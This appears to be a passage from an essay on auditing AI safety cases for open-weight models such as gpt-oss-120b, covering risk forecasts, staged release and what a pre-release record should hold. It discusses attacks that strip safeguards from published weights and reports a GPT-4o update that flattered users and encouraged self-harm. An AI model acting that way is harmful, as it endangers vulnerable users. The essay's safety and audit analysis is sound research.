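Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid trivial acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that dropping it will end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Publishing weights is different because people can describe how it might lead to harm. Withholding them also has drawbacks, since, as Tse and colleagues note, defenders use open models to find weaknesses in their own systems. The 2.6 per cent covers only one side of this comparison, so it does not settle whether to publish.

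Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument may be flawed. If there were a 90 per cent chance that readers should take the stated risk of 0.1 per cent at face value, the combined estimate would still be about 0.35 per cent, more than three times as high.

A developer can reduce the doubt by offering a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a 25 per cent chance of being flawed and either would be enough alone, the chance that both fail is 6.25 per cent, and the risk in the example drops to about 0.7 per cent. The two arguments must be able to fail for different reasons. Two sets of tests that assume attackers have less than $5 million would both fail if an attacker had more.

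### Claims that survive

The groundwater record gives little reason to doubt some claims about AI behaviour. For example, a forecast of how often a hosted model will misbehave in its first three weeks covers few new conditions, and OpenAI has checked such forecasts against the outcome.

Conditional claims can also hold up well. Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the conversations they sampled, so if people began using the model differently, a forecast would no longer apply, but it wouldn't be wrong. The uncertainty is then about whether the condition will hold. The claim "harmless unless someone fine-tunes it" may be true of a published model, but it is of little use to an official who can't stop people from fine-tuning the model.

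The claim for gpt-oss sets a bound on what attackers can do, which is safer than a best estimate of what they will do. One failed attack supports such a bound only if there is reason to think other attacks will not do much better. OpenAI's reason was that it had used its own most effective training methods. That reason was persuasive in 2025, but it gets weaker as methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

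Wallace and colleagues also claimed that gpt-oss added little to the dangers already posed by other open models. This comparative claim may hold up better, since by 2030 an attacker would probably prefer a newer model. But it concerns added risk, and they warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step.

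The best protection against a wrong forecast is being able to act when it fails. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) ties its claim to a risk threshold and to the time a developer needs to notice a problem and respond, with one month as an arbitrary placeholder. Such a claim has to cover only about the next month, and the developer can renew it. Feakins and colleagues say safety cases in other industries are supposed to work this way, with engineers revising them from the first design until they retire the system. They criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous systems, requires developers to collect signs that a safety claim is failing in use, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024).

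A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this protection. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI was able to restore the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than three million times a month.

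The developer can watch the model for longer before publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. This resembles Bredehoeft's proposal to observe a nuclear repository before sealing it. Staged release may reveal faults early, but whatever the developer claims on the day of publication is still a forecast, and the developer cannot act later if it proves wrong.

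### Designing a postaudit for an AI safety case

gpt-oss-120b has been available for 16 months, long enough for a first audit. The auditor would have a great advantage over Konikow, because many unchanged copies of the original system still exist. A well-funded team could repeat OpenAI's attack with the methods of late 2026 and measure how well the model then performs.

It would be harder to tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds. As a compromise, it suggests they show any updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

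A safety case that someone could audit properly would need a fuller record, made before release. The entries below are for an invented model.

| What to record | Invented entry | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, with a date and a probability | 0.1% chance of contributing to a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by the end of 2031 | Fixes what counts as failure |
| Versions covered | The published file, and any version made for under $5 million | Prevents later argument over modified copies |
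| Assumed conditions | Computing prices halve every two years; no new hacking tools | Separates wrong assumptions from wrong reasoning |
| Reasons and known doubts | The model can't plan long attacks; a planning tool might change that | Shows which step failed |
| Smaller predictions | Removing the safeguards will cost at least $50,000 in 2028 | Gives early, frequent tests |
| Measurements | Fixed tests, fixed grading, named sources of incident reports | Stops the standard from drifting |
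| Baseline | Same results as the previous model | Shows whether the safety case improved on a simple guess |

The smaller predictions matter most because the main claim is almost impossible to test. If the true risk were 2.6 per cent rather than 0.1, five years without harm would still be 97 per cent likely. In the earlier example, such a period would only reduce the chance that the argument is flawed from 25 to 23 per cent. For the same reason, Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents.

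The assumed conditions let an auditor do something like a hydrologist's rerun. Suppose the developer predicted that removing the safeguards would cost $50,000, and in 2028 someone does it for $500. The auditor finds that computing became cheaper than the developer had assumed, which alone would have cut the cost to $20,000. The wrong price assumption then explains a factor of 2.5, and the developer's misjudgement of its own safeguards explains the remaining factor of 40.

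Counting actual harm will be difficult when the developer can't see who uses the model. If each incident had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of five incidents became public. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect evidence, such as modified versions on public websites and patterns of abuse on similar hosted models. The record should include an estimate of how much harm these sources miss, or the auditor may take a lack of reported incidents as evidence of safety.

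Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep safety cases up to date and to log known hazards and what they did about each. That is good practice, but overwriting an old version destroys the forecast that an audit would check, so developers should keep a dated copy of every version. Tse and colleagues list changes that should prompt new tests, including new training data and new tools. For models with published weights, the list should also include events outside the developer's control, such as the discovery of a cheap way to remove safeguards.

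The terms that protect the auditor's independence also need to be agreed in advance, because a developer has more reason to grant good terms before a release than after something has gone wrong. METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval for what METR published, and OpenAI limited recommendations to those it could carry out in 14 business days. OpenAI also asked METR to remove one reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

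Williams and colleagues have already built part of such an audit for hosted models. After a model's release, they check whether their list missed any important kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were. A missing kind is their scheme's closest equivalent to Bredehoeft's surprise. If developers checked many safety cases over several years for important omissions in the reasoning, they could count how often these occurred, and readers could use that rate instead of the invented 25 per cent.
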